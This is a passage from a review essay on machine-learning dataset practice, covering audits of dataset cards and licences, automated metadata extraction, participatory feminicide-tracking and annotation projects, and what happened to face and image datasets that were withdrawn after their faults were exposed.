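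Other repositories have similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) covers 25 popular datasets from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. Its checklist is based on the datasheet's questions, and each item scores 1 if the dataset's web page contains the information and 0 if it doesn't. Few datasets scored above half.

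The table compares these results with what Arda and colleagues found in 102 research papers that introduced datasets, most of them popular. The wording of the items differs between audits, so comparisons within a column are safer than those across a row.

| What a reader might ask | 321 Hugging Face cards | 100 datasets in four repositories | 102 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the data contain? | 68% | 92% | 100% |
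| Who made the dataset? | 21% | 86% | 100% |
| Who labelled it? | 12% | 11% | 43% |
| How did they collect the data? | 17% | 53% | 100% |
| How did they clean or process it? | Not reported | 39% | 94% |
| How did they turn annotators' answers into labels? | Not reported | Not reported | 67% |
| What does the licence allow? | 41% | 79% | 24% |
| What are its limitations, or uses to avoid? | 9% | 2% | 95% |

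Readers can usually find out what a dataset contains, but they are much less likely to learn who labelled it, even from a paper. Of the papers, 43 per cent gave at least some demographic information about annotators. Documentation in the repositories was weakest on the people in the data. Of the 38 datasets about people that Rondina and colleagues examined, two had information on consent, and none had an analysis of how the dataset might affect those people.

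Papers contain far more information than cards do about how the makers produced the data, perhaps because reviewers expect a methods section. But only about a quarter of papers state a licence, which people tend to put on the download page. A careful user therefore needs both the paper and the card, but someone who finds a dataset on a platform may never open the paper.

The calculation of labels is less well documented than the 67 per cent suggests. Arda and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether drafted answers matched the papers. Apart from the publisher field, agreement was lowest on how the makers had turned raw annotations into labels, at 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The makers had often written something, but careful readers couldn't agree on what it meant. None of these audits checks whether the makers explained why a label is a fair stand-in for its construct, so a dataset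 could score full marks even if it contained the health algorithm's mistake of predicting cost in place of need.

### Why popular datasets have better cards

Yang and colleagues found that datasets with a non-empty card received 95.0 per cent of all downloads. This does not show that writing a card attracts users, because 82 datasets account for 80 per cent of downloads and the figure depends largely on whether those few have cards.

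Popularity may also lead to documentation. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) explains that Hugging Face's own team and community members added datasets to its library and were encouraged to fill in the cards. They had more reason to write a card for a dataset that was already famous than for one nobody used. A well-funded research group may also produce better data, publicise it more and have more time to document it. In that case, better-documented datasets would be downloaded more even if no user read the cards. Programs can also fetch a dataset through Hugging Face's software library without anyone looking at its page.

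To try to rule out some other explanations, Yang and colleagues compared datasets from the same month and field, and still found longer cards among the more popular ones. This accounts for differences in age and subject, but not in fame or funding. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared the more and less downloaded halves of their sample and found no significant difference in the content of dataset cards. Documentation may differ substantially only between the most and least popular datasets.

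In another test, Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's download ranking from the text of its card. They then deleted the usage instructions from 567 cards, and the average predicted score fell from 0.392 to 0.373. Only the predictions changed, although they describe the result as a decrease in downloads. The model had learnt an association between popularity and usage instructions, which would exist whether the instructions attracted downloads or were added after a dataset became popular.

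They suggest a randomised trial in which researchers add instructions to some of the cards that lack them. This would settle whether the instructions bring in users. The trial would also need to follow what those users did next to find out whether documentation helps people choose suitable data, because more downloads of an unsuitable dataset would be a bad result.

### Answers that are wrong or useless

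Licences provide the clearest evidence that a filled field can be false. A dataset's licence sets out what others may do with the data, such as whether a company can use it in a product. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. They compared the licence category on each platform with the creators' own terms, which they looked for in papers, code repositories and dataset pages.

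Licences were missing for 72 per cent of the datasets on GitHub, 69 per cent on Hugging Face and 70 per cent on Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to code and data. After the manual search, about 31 per cent still had no licence. So for many datasets, the creators had chosen a licence, but it wasn't listed on the page where people were likely to look.

Wrong licences are more dangerous than missing ones, because a cautious company that sees a blank can stop and ask. The table shows what Mahari and colleagues found when a platform listed a dataset as open to commercial use, with counts from their comparison of the two sets of licences.

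| Platform | Listed as open to commercial use | Creators allowed it | No licence found | Creators restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 | 164 | 122 |
| GitHub | 519 | 349 | 112 | 58 |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 | 31 | 7 |

On Hugging Face, 38 per cent of these licence listings were right, and about a quarter were for datasets whose creators had restricted commercial or non-academic use. An audit that checked only whether a licence was listed would have marked all 462 as documented. Mahari and colleagues think the errors usually occur because contributors mistake the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

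Some of the disagreement is debatable because Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that people dispute whether the terms bind anyone who didn't generate the data. They also found that creators became more likely to specify a licence. In most years before 2022, at least half of the datasets had none, compared with 12 per cent of those released in 2023.

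An accurate answer may not help someone use the dataset. Yang and colleagues quote one card's warning that "errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected" in the data, which is probably correct but doesn't help a user find the bad records or decide whether they matter. Another card states that women make up less than half of the speakers in most of its languages, which someone building a speech recogniser could act on. Both answers count as a completed section. Five doctoral students rated 150 of the cards for quality, and the average score was 2.92 out of 5 for describing the dataset and 1.21 for describing how its makers had processed the data.

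Scoring schemes can also leave out the hardest questions. In *A Review of Arabic Post-Training Datasets and Their Limitations*, Alkhowaiter, Alshahrani and colleagues (2025) graded the documentation of 366 datasets on six points: a description, usage instructions, examples, a licence, a paper and the names of the authors or maintainers. They rated documentation "high" quality if it had at least four of these. A dataset card could have all six without any information on how the data was collected or labelled.

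### What requirements have changed

Platforms strongly influence what people document. The table gives the share of datasets in each repository for which Rondina and colleagues found certain information.

| Information | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UC Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to papers or systems using the data | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
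| Licence and terms of use | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates to the dataset | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Possible effects on people in the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Datasets on OpenML document missing values much more often than those on Hugging Face, and updates much less often. Differences in how conscientious the dataset makers are seem unlikely to explain this. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the standard metadata fields each site displays. If a site has a field for something, the information tends to be there, sometimes because software fills it in.

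Templates seem to help less with questions that need thought. GitHub has no standard dataset card, so Yang and colleagues ran a similar analysis on dataset descriptions there. They found a section on the data's structure in 9 per cent, compared with 34 per cent on Hugging Face. Considerations about use appeared in 2 per cent on GitHub and 8 per cent on Hugging Face. The sites host different datasets, which may account for part of the gap. Even on Hugging Face, which has a heading for limitations, more than nine in ten cards had nothing under it.

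On Hugging Face, 99.5 per cent of demonstration apps have a card, because an app won't run without one. The app needs only the card's configuration settings, though, so its owner can meet the requirement without explaining anything. Legal duties have had little visible effect on dataset cards so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found relevant references to the European Union's AI Act in only 211 of them, and more than half of those were statements about compliance or who was responsible for it.

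Arda and colleagues report that more than 700,000 datasets now have metadata in the machine-readable format Croissant. But platforms generate much of this metadata from the data files, and that part leaves out how people collected the data, who annotated it and what biases it has. The total therefore shows how widely platforms have adopted the format, but it too gives very little information about how many datasets have a full account of how they were made.

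For 2026, NeurIPS requires every dataset submission to include a file with Croissant's responsible-AI metadata. An earlier review that Arda and colleagues cite found that only 40 per cent of NeurIPS dataset papers addressed ethical concerns. In surveys after the 2025 acceptance decisions, 16 per cent of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly in hosting their data and generating the metadata.

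The NeurIPS rule will almost certainly increase the number of files. No audit has yet compared what authors wrote in them before and after the requirement, or checked their answers against the data. The evidence so far suggests that requirements make documentation more common, and more complete for short factual items with their own field. It doesn't show that requirements have improved answers about consent, likely harms or the reasons for a label. A useful audit would compare random samples of NeurIPS submissions from before and after the rule. Raters who don't know the year would judge how specific the answers are, and the auditors would ask dataset makers for evidence to support a few of them.

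### Extracting the answers automatically

If the missing information is in a paper, software might be able to copy it into the right fields. Arda and colleagues built CroissantMiner to do this. It converts a paper to plain text, removes the reference list, and gives the rest to a language model with definitions of all 30 Croissant fields. The model is instructed to use only what the paper states and to leave a field empty if the paper doesn't cover it. The program then checks the output's format.

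Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on 88 papers for which the volunteers had helped establish the correct entries. The best system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read each paper in one pass. It scored 0.709 out of 1 and cost about 13 cents a paper. Splitting the job among several steps or specialised programs made the results worse.

The average conceals large differences between fields. The table shows some of the best system's results.

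| Field | Test papers containing the information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 88 of 88 | 0.98 |
| How the makers collected the data | 88 of 88 | 0.94 |
| Annotators' demographics | 38 of 88 | 0.73 |
| Number of labels per item | 53 of 88 | 0.55 |
| Sensitive personal information | 26 of 88 | 0.53 |
| Licence | 22 of 88 | 0.42 |
| How the makers handled missing data | 11 of 88 | 0.25 |

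The system did best where every paper had an answer. It left only 2.4 per cent of the documented responsible-AI fields empty. Its weakness was filling in fields that should have stayed blank. A correct blank earns no credit but an invented answer scores zero, so this fault shows in fields that few papers cover. One of the more cautious systems, which had to find a supporting quotation in the paper for its longer answers, left 14.8 per cent of documented fields empty and scored 0.624 overall.

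Even these scores may be a little high, because another language model graded the longer answers and was usually more lenient than the human raters when it disagreed with them. In a check of 200 of these answers, it matched the human verdict 71.5 per cent of the time. The two human raters agreed with each other only 72 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement arises because the fields themselves are hard to judge.

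CroissantMiner partly addresses the concern that documentation takes too much work, but not Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation, which was that dataset makers should have to stop and think. By the time there is a paper to extract information from, the makers have already collected the data and chosen the labels. The software also can't recover facts that nobody recorded. The 602 papers in the collection contained information for an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields.

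Arda and colleagues propose that the software draft the entries and flag the doubtful ones, and that the dataset's authors then correct them. For fields on which people often disagree, they want the authors to approve the entry explicitly.

Arda and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to worry about this arrangement. The volunteers who established the correct entries also started from a draft, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had ten papers checked again, this time starting from a draft by GPT-5.4. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. At least three people checked each entry both times.

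Part of the change may be harmless, since a paper can support more than one reasonable answer. But people who review a draft seem to tend to accept what it says. Dataset authors know more than outside volunteers and might catch more mistakes, but they are also busier and have a paper to submit. Accepting the draft hardly matters for column names and publication dates, but for biases, consent and the meaning of a label, it would be safer for authors to write their own answers before they see the software's draft.

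## Case reports of participatory and feminist data projects

Audits of published documentation count what dataset makers wrote down, but dataset cards rarely record who made each decision or who could have stopped it. We need case reports for that, and these are usually written by the people who ran the project. For each case, it is useful to ask who chose the problem, who defined the categories, who could veto a decision, who got paid, what changed in the data or the system, and whether the project lasted.

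### Recording killings that governments miss

Some of the fullest reports concern work with activists who record feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Many of these activists prefer that word to "femicide" because it also refers to the state's role in letting such killings continue. Official figures are often poor. Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Data activism against feminicide*, explain that a legal definition may leave out trans women or killings in public places, and that officials misclassify deaths or make records hard to obtain.

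Activists respond by collecting counterdata. Cruxên and colleagues have mapped more than 180 initiatives that produce data about gender-related violence. In Mexico, a geophysicist used daily press reports to build a database of feminicides committed since 2016, which has shown that official figures are too low, according to *Data Justice Stories* (2022). In the United States, Dawn Wilcox, the founder of Women Count USA, was dissatisfied with existing data because it was anonymous. The Atavist Magazine's *14445 and counting femicide* describes how she created a spreadsheet with more than thirty columns, including the victim's name and age, the killer's relationship to her, and whether the killer committed suicide.

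So activists had chosen the problem and defined the categories before any computer scientist became involved. They had also settled what each row represented, which GDELT's codebook left unclear. Each row in Wilcox's spreadsheet is one woman's death. But the work is slow and distressing. Activists search the news, read about one violent death after another, and copy the details into a database field by field, often without pay.

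Data Against Feminicide, which began in 2019 and 2020, tries to make this easier without collecting data itself. Its four leaders include Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, and Helena Suárez Val, who has recorded feminicides in Uruguay for more than ten years. The team interviewed ten activist groups, each for over an hour, then designed two tools with two of the groups. One is a browser extension that highlights names, ages and dates in a news article. The other sends email alerts about possible cases.

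Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *News as Data for Activists*, describe how the alerts work:

1. Every day, the system searches for stories that match a group's keywords, language and region. One of its sources is Media Cloud, an academic archive that gathers stories from more than 60,000 news sites.
2. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, scores each story for relevance. The system keeps those that score above a threshold, normally 0.75.
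3. Other software picks out people, ages and dates, and groups stories that seem to be about the same killing. Activists had told the team how exhausting it was to read many articles about one death.
4. The group receives an email with links to the stories.

This is much like what GDELT does, and the grouping can go wrong in the same ways. But here a person reads each story and decides whether it belongs in the database, so a mistaken alert wastes an activist's time without adding an entry.

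The classifier greatly reduces the number of stories the groups have to read. Women Count USA's broad search matched about 15,000 stories a day, and the classifier passed 0.94 per cent of them, or roughly 140. For MuMaLá, a group that monitors femicides in Argentina, it passed 9 per cent of about 800, or roughly 70. Wilcox reported finding 38 cases in one week, from entirely unfamiliar sources. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, another Argentine group, said the alerts saved time and emotional strain. These comments are encouraging, but they come from groups the system suited, and Bhargava and colleagues don't compare the number of cases a group found with and without the alerts.

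### A classifier that failed three of seven groups

*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes an eight-week pilot with seven groups in the spring of 2021, in which the first version did not suit every group. Three groups in Latin America and one in the United States recorded all feminicides in their area. The other three, all in the United States, recorded only killings of Black women, killings of Black women involving police officers, or missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls.

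The classifier had tested well beforehand. One partner group had supplied a sample search, and the team and a partner had picked out relevant and irrelevant articles as training examples. On 74 articles held back for testing, it classified 81 per cent correctly and caught 93 per cent of the relevant ones (its recall).

Those test results were a poor guide to daily use. If half of the 74 articles were relevant, the classifier must have wrongly accepted about 11 of the 37 irrelevant ones. At that rate, it would have passed more than 4,000 of the 15,000 stories a day for Women Count USA, but it passed about 140. Presumably, the irrelevant test articles were much harder to judge than everyday ones, or the threshold for the alerts was stricter. The single overall score also didn't measure whether the classifier worked for each group.

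In weekly surveys, the groups rated their agreement that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the group recorded | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (four groups) | 3.86 |

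The four general groups found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. The other three groups sometimes found nothing, or received so many irrelevant alerts that they spent more time than before. These three had also given up time to test the tool, through an orientation, weekly surveys, a focus group and a final meeting.

Dogan suggests several causes. The training examples may have included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women, or the search terms may have missed such articles. Journalists also write about these victims differently, and often don't write about them at all. Bhargava and colleagues add that news reports frequently omit a victim's race and misgender trans victims, so an article may lack the information the classifier needs.

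The team had interviewed activists and designed and tested the tools with them, but the classifier still worked worst for groups recording the deaths that the press covers least. Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent such failures. But it probably did help the team notice this one, because a developer who saw only the 81 per cent figure would have had no reason to build anything else.

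### Two classifiers in place of one

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team then built new datasets and models with two of the three groups. The team collected and labelled articles in rounds, each aimed at the current model's weaknesses, and used the labelling to question whom the word "feminicide" included and excluded. They evaluated the models by measurement and by asking the groups whether the results were relevant to them.

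For killings by police, the new system combines two classifiers. The first is trained on all the articles to recognise police violence. The second is trained only on articles about police violence, to separate feminicides from other cases. This division makes sense when examples are scarce, because the first classifier can learn to recognise police violence from the many stories about male victims, which leaves the second with a narrower task. A single classifier trained on few examples might learn only to recognise the killing of a woman, and send the group many articles about domestic murders.

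Bhargava and colleagues report that the specialised models returned "a much higher fraction of relevant results" than the general one, but they don't give the fraction. It is also a measure of precision, the share of alerts that are relevant, rather than recall. A model could raise its precision by rejecting more irrelevant stories without finding any more deaths. That would help a group overwhelmed by alerts, but not one that had received none.

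A classifier can't find stories that are missing from its sources. Many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish through Facebook, text-message groups or PDF files, which the system can't read, and some aren't online at all. The remaining gap therefore mostly affects the groups that the first model served poorly.

### Who controls the alerts, and whether they lasted

Each group has real control: it keeps its own database, decides whether a story becomes a record, and can stop using the alerts at any time. However, the researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University own the servers, and neither Dogan nor Bhargava and colleagues describe a rule that would let a group block a change to the system. Nor do they mention paying the groups. Cruxên and colleagues recommend that governments and funders support this monitoring continuously, since better software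 reduces the hours of unpaid work but leaves the rest unpaid.

The groups' dependence on the researchers became obvious in late 2021, when Media Cloud broke down. The groups received no alerts for more than three months, and use of the system fell. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that an outage can damage relationships with partners, and that running the system from a university leaves open who should own and govern it in the long term.

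According to the organisers' account in Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention*, the project had 26 groups by 2022, and has since run a design process with five Brazilian organisations and started another with Femicide Count Kenya to train a classifier in Swahili. The team writes on Northeastern University's *counterdata network* page that the technology has also spread to groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy. The project has lasted longer than many research prototypes, though the evidence for this comes from the people running it.

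The effects outside the databases are harder to judge. Activists use their data to support families, inform the public and argue for policy changes, but neither Dogan nor Bhargava and colleagues follow a case from an alert to a corrected official record. Their reports are evidence that activists have better tools for holding governments to account, but not that any government has responded.

### Seventy-nine people and a list of categories

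Members of the same team later tried to involve more people in decisions about categories. News reports about feminicide often blame the victim or excuse the killer, and the team wondered whether software could help journalists avoid this. Such software would need examples labelled with good and bad reporting practices. Gao and colleagues describe the workshops and annotation, in which 79 people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025.

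The researchers drafted the first list of categories from existing guidelines for journalists, and participants then changed it. They extended the task to pictures as well as text, and added the use of the passive voice to excuse a perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language coverage. Some participants pointed out that in parts of the Caribbean, mentioning machete blows marks the people involved as poor, so the group broadened a category about portraying people as outsiders.

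The researchers originally planned a single list covering every language and country, but dropped that plan because of problems raised in the first workshop. The English example "passionate outburst" had become "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers held separate workshops in Spanish and English instead of taking a majority vote.

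The Spanish workshop went better than the English one. Most of its 31 participants came from Latin America, and small groups from one country or region could draw on shared knowledge. They reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough to build something for a particular setting. The 14 people in the English workshop came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They had interesting discussions about terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", but struggled to agree on categories based on them. This suggests that shared control over categories works best when participants know the same place, though the comparison covers only two workshops and all the participants already shared feminist commitments.

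The table compares who made the main decisions in the two projects.

| Decision | Email alerts | Annotation workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | Researchers, after interviewing activists | Researchers, with participants free to suggest a different direction |
| What the categories mean | Each group in its own database; researchers and partners in the training data | Researchers wrote a draft, participants proposed changes, and researchers combined them |
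| Which stories to include | Each group, by setting its search and reading the results | Researchers at first, later participants too |
| Whether to carry on | Any group can leave, but researchers run the servers | Any participant can leave; whether to build a tool is still open |

The researchers kept control over pay more clearly than over any other decision. The first workshop was unpaid, partly because 113 people had registered. At the later ones, participants received $60 and discussion group leaders received $100. Twenty-eight people then annotated articles on their own for a base payment of $40, plus $50 to $150 if they did more. They knew in advance that they would be paid, but not how much.

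The researchers considered asking participants how to set these amounts but decided against it, because university budgets and payment rules left little for participants to influence and consulting them might only have been a burden. That is more honest than holding a consultation for show. But the project, though designed to value data work, had trouble paying for it properly. The busiest annotator completed 60 articles and so earned at most $190, or just over $3 an article, and some payments arrived late.

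Participants were mostly positive in the feedback survey, though Gao and colleagues note that people may have kept criticism to themselves. The project has produced a labelled dataset, but they report no finished tool. One participant hoped that the discussions would teach people enough to make an AI system unnecessary. If the group decides not to build one, participants will have helped decide whether the system should exist, which people consulted on a finished design almost never get to do.

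### Votes on food and work on languages

Activists who use the alerts control their own databases, but they don't jointly govern the software. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to let people with competing interests govern an algorithm together. They worked with a charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest organisation isn't necessarily the one with the greatest need.

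Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own priorities, for example by repeatedly choosing between two possible recipients. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the candidates, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count. With three candidates, first place is worth two points, second place one and third place none.

Suppose three models rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two. Under the rule the researchers chose, B wins because no model ranks it last, even though most rank A first. Under a majority vote, the two models in the minority would have had no effect, like the two annotators who were outvoted on the offensive comment.

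Lee and colleagues found that participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that the combined algorithm improved food distribution. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. The case shows that people without technical training can set an algorithm's priorities without a designer interpreting what they said in a workshop. It is weaker evidence that they would keep that control, because a charity that adopts such an algorithm can also replace it.

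*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes the early work of Masakhane, a network for research on African languages in which many participants were researchers themselves. Commercial translation software had neglected most African languages, and a conventional research team would have needed speakers of all of them. Masakhane instead let people join, work on their own languages and co-author the results. Participants produced new datasets and benchmarks, which are standard tests of translation quality, for more than 30 languages, and people checked the translations for about a third of these.

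Of these projects, Masakhane comes closest to the top of Arnstein's ladder, because the people who chose the problem also did the work and published it. The network has also lasted and has since released other language datasets. However, its contributors were largely volunteers who needed time and an internet connection, so speakers with neither could benefit from the translations but had little say in them.

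### What surveys of projects can count

One honest case report can show that shared control is possible, and a detailed one can show how people arranged it. A collection of such reports can't show how often shared control works, because researchers choose which projects to write about. If one project in five succeeded and successes were five times as likely to be published as failures, more than half of the published projects would be successes.

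*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the largest recent collection, maps 131 participatory AI projects from public documents. Thirty per cent were community-led, 20 per cent used co-design, and 17 per cent involved participatory governance, which covers arrangements for public oversight. Public consultations made up 5 per cent and co-governance 2 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that handing over decisions is far more common than consulting.

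The figures can't support that conclusion, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. That rule would exclude a company that held a workshop and ignored the results. Some of the included projects may still give participants little power, since Mushkani kept borderline cases such as systems listed in a city's public register with documented oversight. Mushkani warns that the shares describe the collection, not the field. According to Mushkani, a 2023 review of the field by Delgado and colleagues found that projects differ substantially in how much agency they give participants.

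The stages at which people took part are more informative. A project can count at several stages.

| Stage | Share of the 131 projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 65% |
| Governance | 55% |
| Evaluation | 44% |
| Data collection | 28% |
| Deployment | 25% |
| Design | 18% |
| Training the model | 12% |
| Developing the model | 7% |

Participants in these projects often helped to set the aims and judge the results, but much less often took part in the technical work in between. This matters because the technical work in a data pipeline includes choices about labels and scores. The specialised feminicide classifiers are unusual because activists helped to build the training data.

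Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, found a different pattern in 37 projects, where people most often took part in developing datasets or in deploying and monitoring systems. The two surveys probably disagree because Kim and colleagues deliberately counted work such as labelling data as participation, while Mushkani counted participation only if it gave people influence over decisions. Together, the surveys suggest that many people take part in making datasets, but mostly by supplying labour.

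Kim and colleagues mainly examined how people are invited to take part. Researchers usually recruited participants themselves, often through organisations, and most often approached either people who create data or a system's intended users. Some researchers, like the brokers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed, left out indirect stakeholders such as patients. Published reports often omitted recruitment details, so readers can't always tell who had no chance to take part.

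The surveys also reflect the case reports' point of view. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers they found through their own contacts. They interviewed no members of community groups, a gap they say later studies should fill. Mushkani's sources were mostly in English or German, and half the projects were in North America or Europe.

Failures are especially hard to find. Mushkani's collection has labels for active, completed, published, pilot, funded and legacy projects, but none for projects that failed or that participants abandoned. It gives an end date for only 29 of its 131 projects. Dogan's account of the first feminicide classifier is valuable partly because it reports the low ratings, but that project later recovered. Groups that left a project, or persuaded its organisers not to start it, have less reason to write a paper about it and may have no one to write it.

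### Participation inside companies

The evidence from companies, which build many of the most widely used AI systems, is less encouraging. Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked in commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees generally thought participation was good for society, but it gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

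The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It takes money and time, and tends to depend on scattered individuals or teams. Some worried about exploiting the people they invited. Companies also had no incentive to disclose what they had done, so surveys based on public documents probably under-represent commercial projects. Three of the twelve didn't allow Groves and colleagues to quote them at all.

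Studies led by Emma Kallina reached similar conclusions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kallina and Jatinder Singh interviewed practitioners in companies and other organisations, and 70 per cent said that the range of people they had involved was not inclusive enough. Some groups were hard to identify or contact and had little reason to take part. In 2025, Kallina, Thomas Bohné and Singh again found practitioners asking for clearer guidance and better incentives. Guidance alone seems unlikely to be enough, because even when staff know how to recruit patients, managers can still reject the patients' objections.

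The last obstacle that Groves and colleagues identify is specific to general-purpose systems, whose developers can't easily say whom they will affect. Data Against Feminicide could ask ten groups what they needed because it knew who would use the alerts and what for. A lab that trains a language model may not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to assess benefit claims. The customer knows more about who will be affected, but the lab has already collected and labelled the training data by the time the customer gets involved.

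## What happened to datasets whose faults were exposed

Anyone who downloads a dataset can copy it, edit it and publish the result. If somebody later finds a serious fault, the dataset's makers can delete their own copy and web page, but they can't delete other people's copies. Whether those copies stay in use depends largely on people who may not know about the fault.

### Two face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

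In 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs from the web for training face recognition software. Researchers at Duke University also released DukeMTMC that year, video of people walking around campus, for testing software that follows a person from one camera to the next.

Three years later, an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and reporting in the Financial Times revealed that companies tied to mass surveillance had used both datasets in research. The people in the pictures had not consented. Many of Microsoft's "celebrities" were fairly ordinary citizens, and others were journalists or digital rights activists. Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints* reports that several dataset makers stopped distribution, deleted websites or apologised in response.

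Microsoft and Duke University removed the MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets from their websites in 2019. Microsoft told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the university's student newspaper for breaking the ethics board's rules by filming outdoors instead of indoors and releasing the data without protections. Neither website explained the removal or asked people to stop using the data.

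Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured the effect of the withdrawals. They collected papers that cited either dataset or its main derivatives, and examined a fifth of them. The table shows how researchers obtained the data for the 2020 papers in that sample.

| Source of the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
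| Derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total uses | 73 | 54 |

That scales up to roughly 365 and 270 uses in a single year. Some of the research may have started before the datasets were withdrawn, so not every use shows that somebody ignored a withdrawal. On the other hand, the search missed some papers and could not cover unpublished work in companies.

One derived dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounts for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC. It consists of pictures of people cropped from the original video. It stayed online, so a researcher could download it without learning that the original was no longer available.

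Trained models are even harder to recall because they contain no photographs, and a company can build on one without handling the dataset. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 18 collections of models that were trained on it and released under commercial licences. Microsoft's licence had disappeared along with the website, so even a careful user would have struggled to check the terms after the withdrawal, when the documentation would have been most useful.

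Researchers also had a practical reason to keep using the data, since they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. One student asked on Reddit for a copy of DukeMTMC because papers on their thesis topic relied on it. Another person knew about the privacy investigation and still asked where else to download it. *About Datasets*, Kellenberger's help page for conference authors, forbids reviewers to demand comparisons on withdrawn datasets, though authors may still use one if they carefully justify it.

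The NeurIPS conference went further with one paper that used DukeMTMC. The reviewers liked it, but a separate ethics review criticised the dataset's makers for filming students who probably didn't know and had little power to object. The organisers accepted the paper on condition that its authors removed all the DukeMTMC results, reproduced their findings on other data and told readers not to use the dataset. The organisers checked the final version before confirming the acceptance. This is a rare example of all four of Bovens's steps, although the people held to account were users of the dataset, not its makers.

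### Labels inherited from a dictionary

Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million small pictures that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2008, included pictures of people labelled with slurs. The labels came from WordNet, a database of English words that dates from the 1980s and contains slurs, as a dictionary might. A program searched the web for WordNet's nouns and labelled each picture with the noun used to find it.

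The makers had documented part of the problem, reporting in their paper that 23 per cent of the images, about 18 million, had people in them. They treated this as a fact about the web and did not discuss whether those people had agreed to be included. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) counted the pictures under some of the offensive labels and published examples. The makers withdrew the dataset after the press covered a draft of Prabhu and Birhane's paper.

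Their notice was much clearer than Microsoft's or Duke's. It explained that the images were too small for people to find and remove all the offensive ones, and asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. But two popular subsets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained in use. CIFAR-10 has its own labels, so it doesn't inherit the slurs. Anyone deciding whether to keep a derivative has to check separately whether it inherits each fault.

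ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet. In 2019, ten years after its release, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published a critique of its categories for people, which reached a wide audience through exhibitions and news coverage. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) summarise the response in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. ImageNet's team reviewed 2,832 categories and judged 1,593 potentially offensive. Of the other 1,239, only 158 described something visible in a picture. The team removed more than 600,000 images, and in 2021 it blurred the faces of people who appeared incidentally.

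The visibility test is a test of construct validity. An orphan looks like any other child, so no annotator can reliably apply the label "orphan" to a photograph, even though the word is inoffensive. Yet Prabhu and Birhane found "orphan" and "bad person" in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent, which had kept at least 315 of the categories that ImageNet's team had rejected. Correcting ImageNet did not correct the datasets that others had built from the same dictionary, and unedited copies of ImageNet still circulate.

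The offensive labels would have been just as offensive in 2009, so changing standards don't explain the delay. Peng and colleagues suggest that public concern had grown and that researchers could publish criticism of datasets more easily, partly because a conference on fairness and accountability had started in 2018. If so, the labels remained for a decade partly because people had little to gain from examining them.

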